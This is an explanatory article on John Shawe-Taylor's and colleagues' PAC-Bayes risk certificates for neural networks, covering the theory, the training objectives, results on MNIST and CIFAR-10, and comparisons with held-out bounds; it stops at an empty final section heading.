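# John Shawe-Taylor on risk certificates and self-certified learning for neural networks

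## What a risk certificate is

A risk certificate is an upper limit on how often a classifier will err on new data. People compute it from examples they already have, and it holds with a stated confidence. John Shawe-Taylor, a computer scientist at University College London, has worked on the theory behind such limits since the 1990s. More recently, he and several colleagues have trained neural networks by minimising the limit itself. Their central paper is *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), by María Pérez-Ortiz, Omar Rivasplata, Shawe-Taylor and Csaba Szepesvári, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2021. They ask whether a network can learn from all the available data and still come with a trustworthy figure for its error.

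### Bounding the error of a fixed classifier

A classifier that mislabels 10 of 1,000 examples has an error rate of 1% on those examples. Someone who plans to use it wants to know what error rate its makers can promise on new examples. They can't promise 1% from this result alone, because a classifier with a true error rate of 1.5% would, by luck, make ten or fewer mistakes in 1,000 more than one time in ten.

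The user wants to know the risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the data source. A loss is a penalty for each prediction. Under the zero-one loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the true error rate. Nobody can observe the risk, because nobody has the whole data source. People can observe the empirical risk, the average loss on a given set of examples, which is 1% here.

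A risk certificate assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source and that new examples will come from the same source. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the model and says that every result depends on it. Langford's running example, a classifier that predicts rain, doesn't quite meet this assumption, since only well-separated days are close to independent.

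If the 1,000 examples played no part in choosing the classifier, each one is like a flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability equal to the risk. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of ten or fewer errors for any assumed risk. This probability falls as the assumed risk rises, and it reaches 5% at a risk of about 1.7%, which is the held-out bound. The 5% is the permitted probability of failure, written δ, and the confidence is 1 − δ, or 95%. Confidence describes the procedure. If many people repeated it with fresh sets of examples, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true risk.

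A common shortcut adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the observed error rate, where m is the number of examples. On the same data it gives 4.9%, nearly three times the exact answer. The shortcut is least accurate when errors are rare, as they are for good classifiers.

Statistically, the held-out bound can hardly be improved, but it requires examples that could have been used for training. Langford notes that for some natural pairings of algorithm and problem, training on those extra examples would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. This case is extreme, but it explains why people have wanted bounds they can compute on data the classifier has also learnt from.

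### Why training data give vacuous bounds for large networks

The coin-flip argument would fail if the classifier had been trained on the same 1,000 examples. Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* that the inequality holds for a predictor fixed before the data arrive, whereas training picks a predictor because it did well on those data. If there are enough candidates, some will do well on the data by chance.

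The standard fix is the union bound, which requires the bound to hold for all M candidates at once and replaces log(1/δ) in the shortcut with log(M/δ). A short list of candidates widens the margin only slightly. With a thousand candidates, the margin in the example grows from 3.9 percentage points to 7.0.

A neural network with 471,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 15 million possible settings. With that many candidates and 55,000 training examples, the margin is roughly 970 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound carries no information.

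Subtler measures of capacity do not solve the problem. The best known is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first hidden layer are enough to make bounds based on VC dimension vacuous.

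One of their experiments shows that more careful arithmetic alone would not fix the problem. They trained a network with 600 hidden units on true labels, and the same architecture on randomly assigned labels. Training error was 0.1% with the true labels and 0.7% with the random ones. On new images, the first network had an error of 1.8% and the second 50.8%, about the same as guessing. A bound that depends only on training error and network size has to cover both cases, so it cannot be much lower for the first network than for the second. Any better bound needs some quantity that differs between the two.

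### The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") provide risk certificates for probabilistic neural networks. Training such a network produces a probability distribution over weights, and the network draws new weights from it for each prediction. The distribution is usually Gaussian, so each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. The network's risk is its average risk over these draws.

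The theory compares two distributions over weights. The prior, Q⁰, is a reference distribution chosen without using the examples on which the certificate is computed. The posterior, Q, is the distribution that training produces. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior need not be derived from the prior by Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) explains that the prior can be a purely analytical device and the posterior can be any distribution.

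The KL divergence, KL(Q‖Q⁰), measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between their density under Q and their density under Q⁰. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, it equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

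If the posterior puts all its weight on one of M classifiers that the prior weights equally, the divergence is log M, so the earlier count of candidates is a special case. Langford's rain example shows on a small scale how much the error interval widens when the classifier is evaluated on its training data. A classifier that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days were held out, the exact interval for its true error is 30% to 47%. If they were training days and the prior gave that classifier a weight of one tenth, the interval is 26% to 51%.

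John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the theorem on which the certificates rest in 2001, and Andreas Maurer later sharpened it. In the form that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use, it requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a certification set of n independent examples, which are the examples on which the certificate is computed. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once:

kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖Q⁰) + log(2√n/δ) ] / n

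Here L̂(Q) is the empirical risk on the certification set and L(Q) is the risk. The lower-case kl is the divergence between two biased coins:

kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The kl divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q, so an upper bound on it also gives an upper bound on the risk. The certificate is the largest value of L(Q) that satisfies the inequality.

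On the right-hand side, the KL term measures how much the network has learnt beyond the prior. The logarithm increases with the confidence required, but it is small, about 9 when n is 30,000 and δ is 5%. Both terms are divided by n, the number of certification examples. A low certificate therefore depends mostly on keeping the posterior close to the prior. For a network with an empirical risk of 1% on those 30,000 examples, the certificate would be 1.3% with a KL divergence of zero, 2.1% with a divergence of 100, 6.0% with 1,000, and nearly 19% with 5,000.

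Because the inequality holds for all posteriors Q at once, training can use the certification examples to search for the Q with the lowest bound, and the guarantee still holds for the Q it finds. The KL term in the bound accounts for this search.

The prior, unlike the posterior, must be chosen before the examples are drawn. Otherwise, someone could centre the prior on the finished weights of the network that memorised random labels. The posterior could then stay close to the prior, making the KL divergence about zero. The empirical risk would also be about zero, so the formula would certify the network as a near-perfect classifier even though it can only guess on new examples. Langford describes the rule as a game in which the learner commits to a prior, a verifier draws the examples, and only then does the learner choose a posterior.

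The theorem covers only the network that redraws its weights for every prediction, but a user may well prefer a single fixed network at the mean of the distribution. For linear classifiers, the fixed classifier errs at most twice as often as the randomised one, so doubling the bound covers the fixed classifier too. Dziugaite and Roy left tighter bounds on the mean network's error to later work.

### From the first theorems to large networks

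This line of work starts with *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). Shawe-Taylor's 2010 slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe it as the first formal link between generalisation and "evidence", a Bayesian measure of how well a model accounts for its data. The 1997 bound used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of classifiers consistent with the training data, and it still depended on the dimension of the space. David McAllester proved the first proper PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. Their appeal, according to *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), is that a user can write knowledge of the problem into the prior and keep a guarantee that is valid for any source of independent examples. A badly chosen prior makes the bound weak but not false.

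The idea of a self-bounding algorithm has a separate origin in Freund's *Self Bounding Learning Algorithms* (1998), which defined it as one that outputs a hypothesis together with a reliable upper bound on the hypothesis's error. Freund started from the learning algorithm and used no prior. For example, a program might grow a decision tree by choosing the best split at each step. If one split is always clearly the best, a different sample would almost certainly have produced the same tree, so there is little reason to loosen the bound to account for all the trees the program might have grown. Freund also noted that, unlike with cross-validation, the algorithm can learn from all of the data, an advantage Shawe-Taylor's group later stressed.

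In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana remarked that the known bounds for neural networks were extremely loose and often amounted to "always err". They instead bounded the error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. They trained a tiny network with two hidden units on 100 or 200 examples, then added as much Gaussian noise to each weight as they could with only a small loss of accuracy. Weights that tolerate a lot of noise add little to the KL divergence. The resulting bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower than those for the fixed network.

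The choice of prior remained a weak point. A data-free prior, which in this literature is centred on random initial weights, is what Rivasplata and colleagues call "a wild guess" about where training will end. In 2007, well before the papers on large networks, Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed learning the prior from some of the data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (2012), by Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, developed the method for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in a high-dimensional space. They trained a classifier on one part of the training set, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The final classifier could still learn from the whole training set. They granted that this might look like "cheating" but answered that the bound uses only examples that were not used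 to learn the prior. Because this makes n smaller, the reduction in KL has to outweigh the loss of examples. In their experiments, the new bounds could be significantly tighter than the old ones.

Dziugaite and Roy then applied PAC-Bayes to networks with far more weights than training examples. They used 55,000 MNIST training images, split into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. After training each network normally, they minimized the bound itself by gradient descent on the mean and variance of every weight. They hypothesized that ordinary training succeeds when it finds a wide region of nearly equally good solutions. A broad posterior can cover such a region while keeping the KL term modest. For networks of up to 2.4 million weights, they obtained error bounds between 16% and 22%, the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of this kind.

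The upper bound on VC dimension is 26 million for both the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels, so it can't distinguish them. The theorem can, because its bound depends on the KL divergence, which was 5,144 with true labels and 201,131 with random ones. This gave a bound of 16% for the first network and a vacuous bound for the second, which had memorised noise. However, a plain held-out bound on these classifiers came to about 3%.

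### Self-certified, and how tight

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues aimed to close that gap by combining learnt priors with new training objectives. One objective comes from the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, a relaxation of the theorem above that is tighter than the classic one when risks are small. The bound first appeared in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, a 2019 preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári that Shawe-Taylor did not co-author.

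Their paper calls a learning method self-certified if it uses all the available data to produce a predictor together with a reasonably tight risk certificate valid on unseen data. When the prior is learnt, every example still helps to train the posterior, but the certificate is computed only on examples not used to learn the prior.

The workshop paper *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) defines a "reasonably tight" bound as one of the same order of magnitude as the best test error reported for the dataset. A bound is non-vacuous if it is below 100%, which is a much easier standard to meet. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were non-vacuous, but at 16% or more they were about an order of magnitude above the test errors of the ordinary networks, which were under 2%.

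The definition is lenient, since a certificate of 4% would pass where the best published error is 1%, and that difference may matter a good deal to a user deciding whether to rely on the classifier. It is also hard to apply for a hospital or a bank with its own data, which has no published record to compare against. The same paper also gives a stricter standard, that a tight value should be very close to the error it estimates. A certificate can meet the first standard while falling well short of the second.

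## Training a network and computing its certificate

A certificate is low only if the posterior classifies well and stays close to its prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues search for such a posterior in two rounds of training, then compute the certificate separately. They developed the procedure mainly on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

### Two rounds of training

In the first round of training, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw initial weights at random and train an ordinary network on half of the training images. The trained weights become the means of the prior. Every weight in the prior has the same standard deviation, which the researchers picked from seven values between 0.005 and 0.1.

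They found that the prior overfits easily in this round, so they used dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step to keep the network from relying on a few of them. The posterior did not need dropout. Training the posterior for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of the usual 100 did no harm, which they attribute to the KL term.

In the second round, the posterior starts as a copy of the prior. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight's mean μ and standard deviation σ to lower a PAC-Bayes bound. This round uses all 60,000 images, including the half that trained the prior.

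Gradient descent has to work out how the loss changes with μ and σ, even though the network computes its loss from randomly drawn weights. The solution is to draw the randomness separately. At each step the program draws a standard Gaussian number V for every weight and sets

W = μ + σV

Once V is fixed, W is a smooth function of μ and σ, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradients. Charles Blundell and colleagues used the same technique in 2015 in Bayes by Backprop, a Bayesian training method, and it takes at most about twice as much computation as standard backpropagation.

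The KL divergence is a sum over weights. If the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, each weight contributes

½ [ log(σ₀²/σ²) + (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 ]

A weight that keeps its standard deviation and shifts its mean by a tenth of σ₀ adds only 0.005 to the divergence. The fully connected network in these experiments, with two hidden layers of 600 units, has about 836,000 weights. If they all shifted that far, the divergence would be about 4,200. With 30,000 certification examples, the certificate would be 13% even if the network classified every example correctly.

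### A loss that gradient descent can use

The zero-one loss gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no label. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, while the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1. They fix this by treating any probability below p_min = 0.00001 as if it were p_min, and then dividing by the largest value the loss can now take:

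loss = −log( max(p, p_min) ) / log(1/p_min)

Here p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.06 when p is one half, and 1 when p is at or below p_min.

A bound on this loss can be lower than the error rate. Their best MNIST network had a certificate of 0.78% for the rescaled cross-entropy but mislabelled 1.04% of the test images. The loss bound can be converted into an error bound, because a mislabelled image has p of at most one half and so a loss of at least 0.06. But the resulting error bound is loose, since 0.78% would become 13%.

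They get a much better figure by applying the theorem directly to the zero-one loss after training. This works because counting errors needs no gradient and the theorem holds for every posterior, however it was found.

The drawback is that training lowers a bound on the cross-entropy, while the user cares about the bound on the error rate. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) point out in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that the minima of the two losses do not necessarily coincide for PAC-Bayes bounds, though people usually expect them to. A PAC-Bayes bound weighs the loss against the KL term, and the right balance for cross-entropy need not be right for errors. In the 2021 results, for example, one training objective gave a convolutional network with a data-free prior a lower cross-entropy certificate than another did (12.6%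 against 14.5%), but a higher error-rate certificate (22.8% against 21.7%).

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) avoids the substitute loss. If the program draws weights for the hidden layers only, the last layer's scores for the labels are Gaussian with known means and variances. The probability that a wrong label outscores the right one is then a smooth function of these, so gradient descent can lower the error rate directly. *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026) introduces another method for losses without usable gradients.

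### The classic, quadratic and lambda objectives

Write K for the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, which is the KL divergence plus a logarithmic confidence term, divided by n. No explicit formula turns the theorem into a limit on the risk L in terms of K and the empirical risk L̂. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore trained on three looser bounds that do have formulas:

- Classic: L̂ + √(K/2)
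- Quadratic: ( √(L̂ + K/2) + √(K/2) )²
- Lambda: L̂/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)), for any λ between 0 and 2

During training, L̂ is the average rescaled cross-entropy.

The classic bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(L̂‖L) ≥ 2(L − L̂)². The quadratic bound comes from a refined version, kl(L̂‖L) ≥ (L − L̂)²/(2L), which holds whenever L exceeds L̂. Both replace the kl divergence with a smaller expression, and the closer that expression is to the kl divergence, the tighter the resulting bound. The refined expression is the larger of the two when L is below 1/4, because 1/(2L) is then more than 2.

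A coin that seldom comes up "error" gives steadier results than a fair one, so a low observed error rate is a more precise estimate of the true rate. The classic bound adds the same margin, √(K/2), whatever the risk. The refined inequality gives a margin of √(2LK), which shrinks as the risk does. L then appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving the resulting quadratic in √L gives the quadratic bound.

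Niklas Thiemann and colleagues published the lambda bound in 2017. It starts from the same inequality and removes the square root by introducing λ. Training alternates between improving the posterior and improving λ. With the best λ, the lambda bound equals the quadratic bound, so any difference between networks trained with the two bounds must come from the optimisation or the choice of settings.

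Suppose the empirical risk is 2% and K is 0.0015. The classic bound is then 4.7%, and the quadratic bound is 2.9%. Solving the original inequality numerically also gives 2.9%, so the quadratic bound is almost as tight in this case.

A loose bound also misdirects training. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that a better approximation helps mainly because its gradient points in a better direction. In the example just given, a small increase in K raises the exact bound 2.7 times as much as an equal increase in empirical risk. The ratio is 3.1 for the quadratic bound and 9.1 for the classic bound, so training on the classic bound penalises movement away from the prior far too heavily. The results for the convolutional network with a data-free prior are consistent with this. The classic objective left the posterior with a KL/n of 0.062 and an empirical error of 9.3%, while the quadratic objective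 reached 0.104 and 5.4%.

### From the trained network to a number

For the final certificate, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues drop the approximations and use the theorem itself. They cannot compute the probabilistic network's empirical risk exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many weight settings. Following Langford and Caruana, they estimate it by drawing m = 150,000 complete sets of weights from the posterior, measuring the error rate of each on the certification set, and taking the average.

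This average is itself an estimate, so it needs its own margin. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the kl divergence between the sampled average and the true empirical risk is no more than log(2/δ′)/m. Let f*(x, b) stand for the largest y for which kl(x‖y) is at most b. The certificate applies this function twice:

L(Q) ≤ f*( f*( sampled error, log(2/δ′)/m ), K )

The inner step accounts for sampling the weights, and the outer step for sampling the data. There is no formula for f*, but kl(x‖y) increases as y rises above x, so a computer can approximate f* by testing values of y. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set δ to 0.025 and δ′ to 0.01, which makes the overall confidence 96.5%.

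Using more draws tightens the certificate. The inner step raises a sampled error of 1% to 1.09% with 150,000 draws, but would raise it to 2.4% with 1,000, even before the outer step increases it further. Because the computation is slow, *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* uses only 10,000 draws for its preliminary comparisons.

One fully connected network was trained on the quadratic objective with a data-free prior, so all 60,000 training images can serve as the certification set. The published KL/n is 0.1383, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8,300. The confidence term, log(2√60,000/0.025), is 9.9, or 0.0002 when divided by 60,000. Adding this to KL/n gives a K of about 0.1385.

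The published empirical risk is 0.0951. The task is to find the y at which kl(0.0951‖y) reaches 0.1385. At y = 0.25 the divergence is 0.078, which is too low, and at y = 0.35 it is 0.175, which is too high. The crossing point is at 0.3155, so the certificate is 31.55%. (The published figures agree if 0.0951 already includes the margin for sampling weights. Adding that margin again would give 31.9%.)

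The KL term accounts for nearly all of the gap between 9.5% and 31.6%. The network's error on the test images was 9.2%, less than a third of the certified bound. The example also shows the benefit of the exact calculation, since the same inputs would give 35.8% with the classic formula and 44.7% with the quadratic one. The quadratic formula is the weaker of those two here because the bounds are above 1/4.

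### Results on MNIST

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the three objectives with Bayes by Backprop, which minimises L̂ + η·KL/n for a chosen factor η. The theorem can still certify the resulting network, even though that expression is not a bound on the risk. The table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network. Test error is measured on the randomised network, which is the one the certificate covers.

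| Objective | Certificate, learnt prior | Test error, learnt prior | Certificate, data-free prior | Test error, data-free prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1.55% | 1.04% | 21.65% | 5.13% |
| Lambda | 1.86% | 1.06% | 22.02% | 3.97% |
| Classic | 1.66% | 1.23% | 22.77% | 8.69% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 5.38% | 1.04% | 36.45% | 1.54% |

With a learnt prior, the quadratic objective produced a certificate half a percentage point above the test error. This meets the group's definition of "reasonably tight", and arguably their stricter standard. The 2019 preprint *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* had reached a certificate of about 2.3% with a test error of about 1.4%.

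Bayes by Backprop matched the quadratic objective on test error, but its certificate was more than three times as high. Bayes by Backprop lets the posterior move further from the prior, which raises the certificate. An ordinary network of the same design, trained without any bound, made slightly fewer errors (0.92%) but had no certificate.

The table gives limited evidence for ranking the three bounds. The difference between 1.04% and 1.06% is two of the 10,000 test images. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replaced the Gaussian distributions over weights with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the classic objective gave the better certificate, 1.55% against 1.67% for the quadratic.

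The prior affects the certificate far more than the objective does. Learning the prior cut the quadratic certificate from 21.65% to 1.55%, while changing the bound never moved the certificate by much more than a percentage point. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) also found that data-free priors were far from competitive. The network at the centre of the learnt prior already had a test error of 1.04% before the second round of training, which did not change that figure.

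The same pattern explains most of the gain over earlier work. In *Data-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors via Differential Privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy trained a prior on the whole training set and certified the posterior on the same images. To correct for using the data twice, they added a term based on differential privacy, a limit on how much any single example can influence the result. They could guarantee that their training method satisfies that limit only if it runs forever. Their lowest certificate on MNIST was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%. A network with a 6% error had a certificate of 65%.

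On the same fully connected architecture, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 2.79% and a test error of 2.02%. They used separate examples for the prior and the certificate, so they needed no correction. The classic objective gave 2.84% with the same prior and training method, so their improved bounds contributed little.

The method could produce better data-free certificates. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* reports a rerun of the standard training method on nearly the same convolutional network. With the KL term at half weight during training, the quadratic objective gave a certificate of 15.9% instead of 21.65%. Using the exact inversion as the objective gave 15.0%, and training on the error rate gave 13.5%. With a learnt prior, the improvement was much smaller, from 1.55% to 1.44% at best.

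Halving the KL term only affects which posterior the training finds. The certificate still includes the full divergence, so the guarantee remains valid. But giving the KL term too little weight worsens the certificate. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cut the term to a thousandth or less, the test error on the data-free convolutional network fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, while the certificate rose from 21.65% to 28.2%.

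### Choosing settings by certificate

Training a network requires choosing settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and dropout rate. People usually try many combinations and compare them on a validation set, which takes more examples away from training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared combinations by their certificates instead. They had no useful certificate for the ordinary network, so they had to reserve 2,400 MNIST images for validation.

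To check that the certificate is a sensible guide, they trained the convolutional network more than 600 times with different hyperparameters, using a tenth of the MNIST training images so that the results would include some poor networks. They varied the standard deviation of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for each round of training. Runs with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. The relation was clearest for the zero-one certificate and the randomised network, and looser for the single network at the posterior mean, which the certificate doesn't cover. It was noisier among poor networks than among good ones. In another experiment, they kept the hyperparameters fixed and varied the number and width of the layers. The certificate and the test error again rose together.

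The lowest of many certificates may be low by luck, so choosing it requires a statistical correction. The choice also covers the prior's standard deviation and dropout rate, although the prior is supposed to be fixed in advance. A union bound over all C candidate certificates handles both problems and adds log(C)/n to K.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues leave this term out of their certificate formula. They argue that it would hardly matter, since even 42 million combinations would add only about 0.0006 with 30,000 certification examples. In the earlier example, with an empirical risk of 2% and a K of 0.0015, that would raise the certificate from 2.9% to 3.0%. The grid they describe for the quadratic objective has 1,260 combinations, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the certificate.

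## Whether the certificate can replace a test set

Learning the prior cut the MNIST certificate from 21.65% to 1.55%, but it requires splitting the data, much like a train/test split. The posterior still trains on both parts, so the case for self-certified learning depends on how much that improves the posterior.

### How much data the prior needs

*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* gives certificates for small, fully connected networks on six datasets, with several ways of dividing the training data. The columns show the share of the training data used for the prior.

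| Dataset | Total examples | Certificate, 0% | Certificate, 50% | Certificate, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,751 | 53.1% | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 48.5% | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Har | 10,299 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 44.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 32.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

Learning the prior from half the data lowered every certificate, usually by a large factor. Using more than half improved the certificate only on the two largest datasets. On Spambase, a collection of emails labelled as spam or not, raising the share used for the prior from 50% to 90% lowered the test error slightly, from 6.5% to 6.2%. But it cut the certification set from 1,840 emails to about 370, and the certificate got worse. With the same 90% share, MNIST still had 6,000 images left for certification.

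The posteriors in these experiments hardly moved from their priors. On Spambase, with half the data used for the prior, KL/n was 0.0003, which makes the whole divergence about 0.6. The theorem adds a confidence term of 8.1 to this. Across Spambase networks with between 1,404 and 1.5 million parameters, KL/n never exceeded 0.0006 and the certificate stayed between 12.0% and 13.2%. The researchers saw this as a promising sign for very large networks. They also suggested a less favorable explanation, that the priors were already so good that the posteriors did not need to move far from them.

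### When the posterior stays at the prior

The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, a harder task with small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers on it, using 50% or 70% of the training images for the prior.

With 15 layers, about 13 million parameters and 70% of the images used for the prior, training with the quadratic objective produced a certificate of 18.06% and a test error of 14.63%. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 14.90%, so the second round of training, which added 15,000 training images, reduced the number of errors on the 10,000 test images by only 27. The KL divergence was about 42 (KL/n = 0.0028), compared with about 8,300 for the data-free MNIST network in the worked example.

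If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the certificate is a held-out bound for a network trained on one set of examples and tested on another. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) shows that the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem is then the same as the Chernoff bound, a common held-out bound, except that it has log(2√n/δ) in place of log(1/δ). This larger term makes it looser than the Chernoff bound, which is itself looser than the exact binomial calculation.

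The MNIST result shows the size of these differences. If a fixed network misclassifies 1.04% of 30,000 held-out images, the exact held-out bound at 96.5% confidence is 1.15% and the Chernoff bound is 1.20%. The PAC-Bayes theorem gives about 1.3% even with zero divergence, and the published certificate was 1.55%. Part of the remaining gap arises because the probabilistic network had a higher empirical risk on its certification images, 1.27%. At that rate, the exact held-out bound would still be only 1.4%.

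On CIFAR-10 the gap is wider. If a fixed network had the prior's 14.90% error on 15,000 held-out images, its bound would be about 15.4%. The certificate was 18.06% with the quadratic objective and 16.67% with the classic one. The held-out bound also covers an ordinary network with fixed weights, the kind most people would want to use.

The posterior learned more when the prior was weaker, but the certificate got worse. With nine layers and half the images used for the prior, the lambda objective lowered the test error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1%, with a certificate of 37.3%. The classic objective left the error at 25.4% and certified 29.0%. The more accurate network had a certificate eight points higher because moving the posterior away from the prior increased the KL term, which added more to the certificate than the drop in errors took off.

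*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a good bound sometimes requires a learnt prior. For a common type of PAC-Bayes bound, the best possible data-free prior is the average of the posteriors that training would produce over all possible datasets. Nobody could compute this prior without knowing the data source. In the paper's example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples whose inputs are mostly noise, and the earliest examples affect the weights most. Even the ideal data-free prior doesn't reflect the noise in those particular examples, so the bound is vacuous. A prior that uses the first 24 examples lowers the bound to about 15%.

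Still, they advise anyone who only wants the tightest bound to train on most of the data and hold out a small part. They value PAC-Bayes bounds for helping to explain why a learning method generalises, which a held-out bound can't do because it only confirms that a particular classifier works.

### The claim of success on small datasets

Holding out data does more harm when there is little of it. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this case by randomly removing up to 98% of the examples from the Bioresponse, Spambase, Har and Mammography datasets. They then compared probabilistic networks trained on all the remaining data with ordinary networks trained on 90% of it and certified on the other 10%.

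Once they had removed at least three quarters of the data, the self-certified networks had clearly tighter bounds. The difference was largest on the two smallest datasets, where the held-out bounds reached 70% to 80% while the certificates stayed below 20% on Spambase and below 50% on Bioresponse. They concluded that their method had already achieved self-certified learning for small datasets.

However, the comparison favours the certificates because they are computed on many more examples. Removing 98% of Spambase leaves 92 emails, so a 10% test set has nine. A network that classified all nine correctly would get a held-out bound of 31%. The self-certified networks used 50% to 80% of the data for the prior, which left up to 46 emails for the certificate. On 46 emails with no errors, the held-out bound would be 7%, while the certificate would be 13% even with no divergence between the posterior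 and the prior.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on the size of the test set, and say that holding out 20% gave similar results. But 20% of 92 emails is only about 18, and even a classifier that made no errors on those would get a held-out error bound of 17%. A fair test would allow as much freedom in choosing the split for the held-out method as for the certificate.

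The researchers tried several shares of the data for the prior and kept the one with the best certificate, so the certificate also needs a correction for that choice. A union bound over such choices barely changes the certificate with 30,000 certification images, but with 46 emails it would raise a certificate of 19% to about 22% if they tried four shares.

The Spambase figure is hard to explain at the smallest size. With 46 certification emails and no divergence, one error gives a certificate of 19% and two errors give 23%. To get a certificate below 20%, a network that has learnt from a few dozen emails must therefore make at most one mistake in 46. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, a similar network trained on about 3,700 emails misclassified 6.5% of its test set, equivalent to three in 46.

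### Tuning both methods for thirty examples

Foong and colleagues compared the two methods more evenly by asking how tight each bound could be if they optimised everything for it, including the learning algorithm. They generated artificial problems, each with about 30 to 60 examples, in which a classifier must assign points on a line to one of two classes. They trained neural networks on 80,000 of these problems to take in a dataset and return a classifier. One set of networks learnt to minimise PAC-Bayes bounds, and another learnt to minimise errors on held-out examples. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new problems, trying different ways of splitting the data for both methods.

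The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the examples for the prior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff held-out bound. But the exact binomial bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was tighter than all of them. For a dataset of 30 examples, that means training on 12 and testing on 18.

Although the held-out classifier had the tighter bound, its true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier with the same split, because it had learnt from fewer than half the examples. The held-out method is therefore the better choice here only if proving that the error rate is below a limit matters more than making accurate predictions. Retraining on all the examples after the test wouldn't solve this, because the bound covers only the tested classifier.

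Foong and colleagues also explain why PAC-Bayes falls short. They prove that no bound derived from the general theorem behind most known PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter, on average, than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with log(2√n/δ) replaced by log(1/δ). When the posterior equals the prior, that ideal bound is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact binomial bound. Matching the best held-out bound in that case would therefore require a new kind of proof.

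Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that their findings disagree with those of Foong and colleagues. They point out that they used real datasets and trained their networks by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, whereas Foong and colleagues used artificial one-dimensional problems and algorithms that were themselves learnt. Foong and colleagues' experiment is still the better guide to which bound is tighter, because they let each method use the split that suited it best, though one-dimensional problems are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

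### The return to data-free priors

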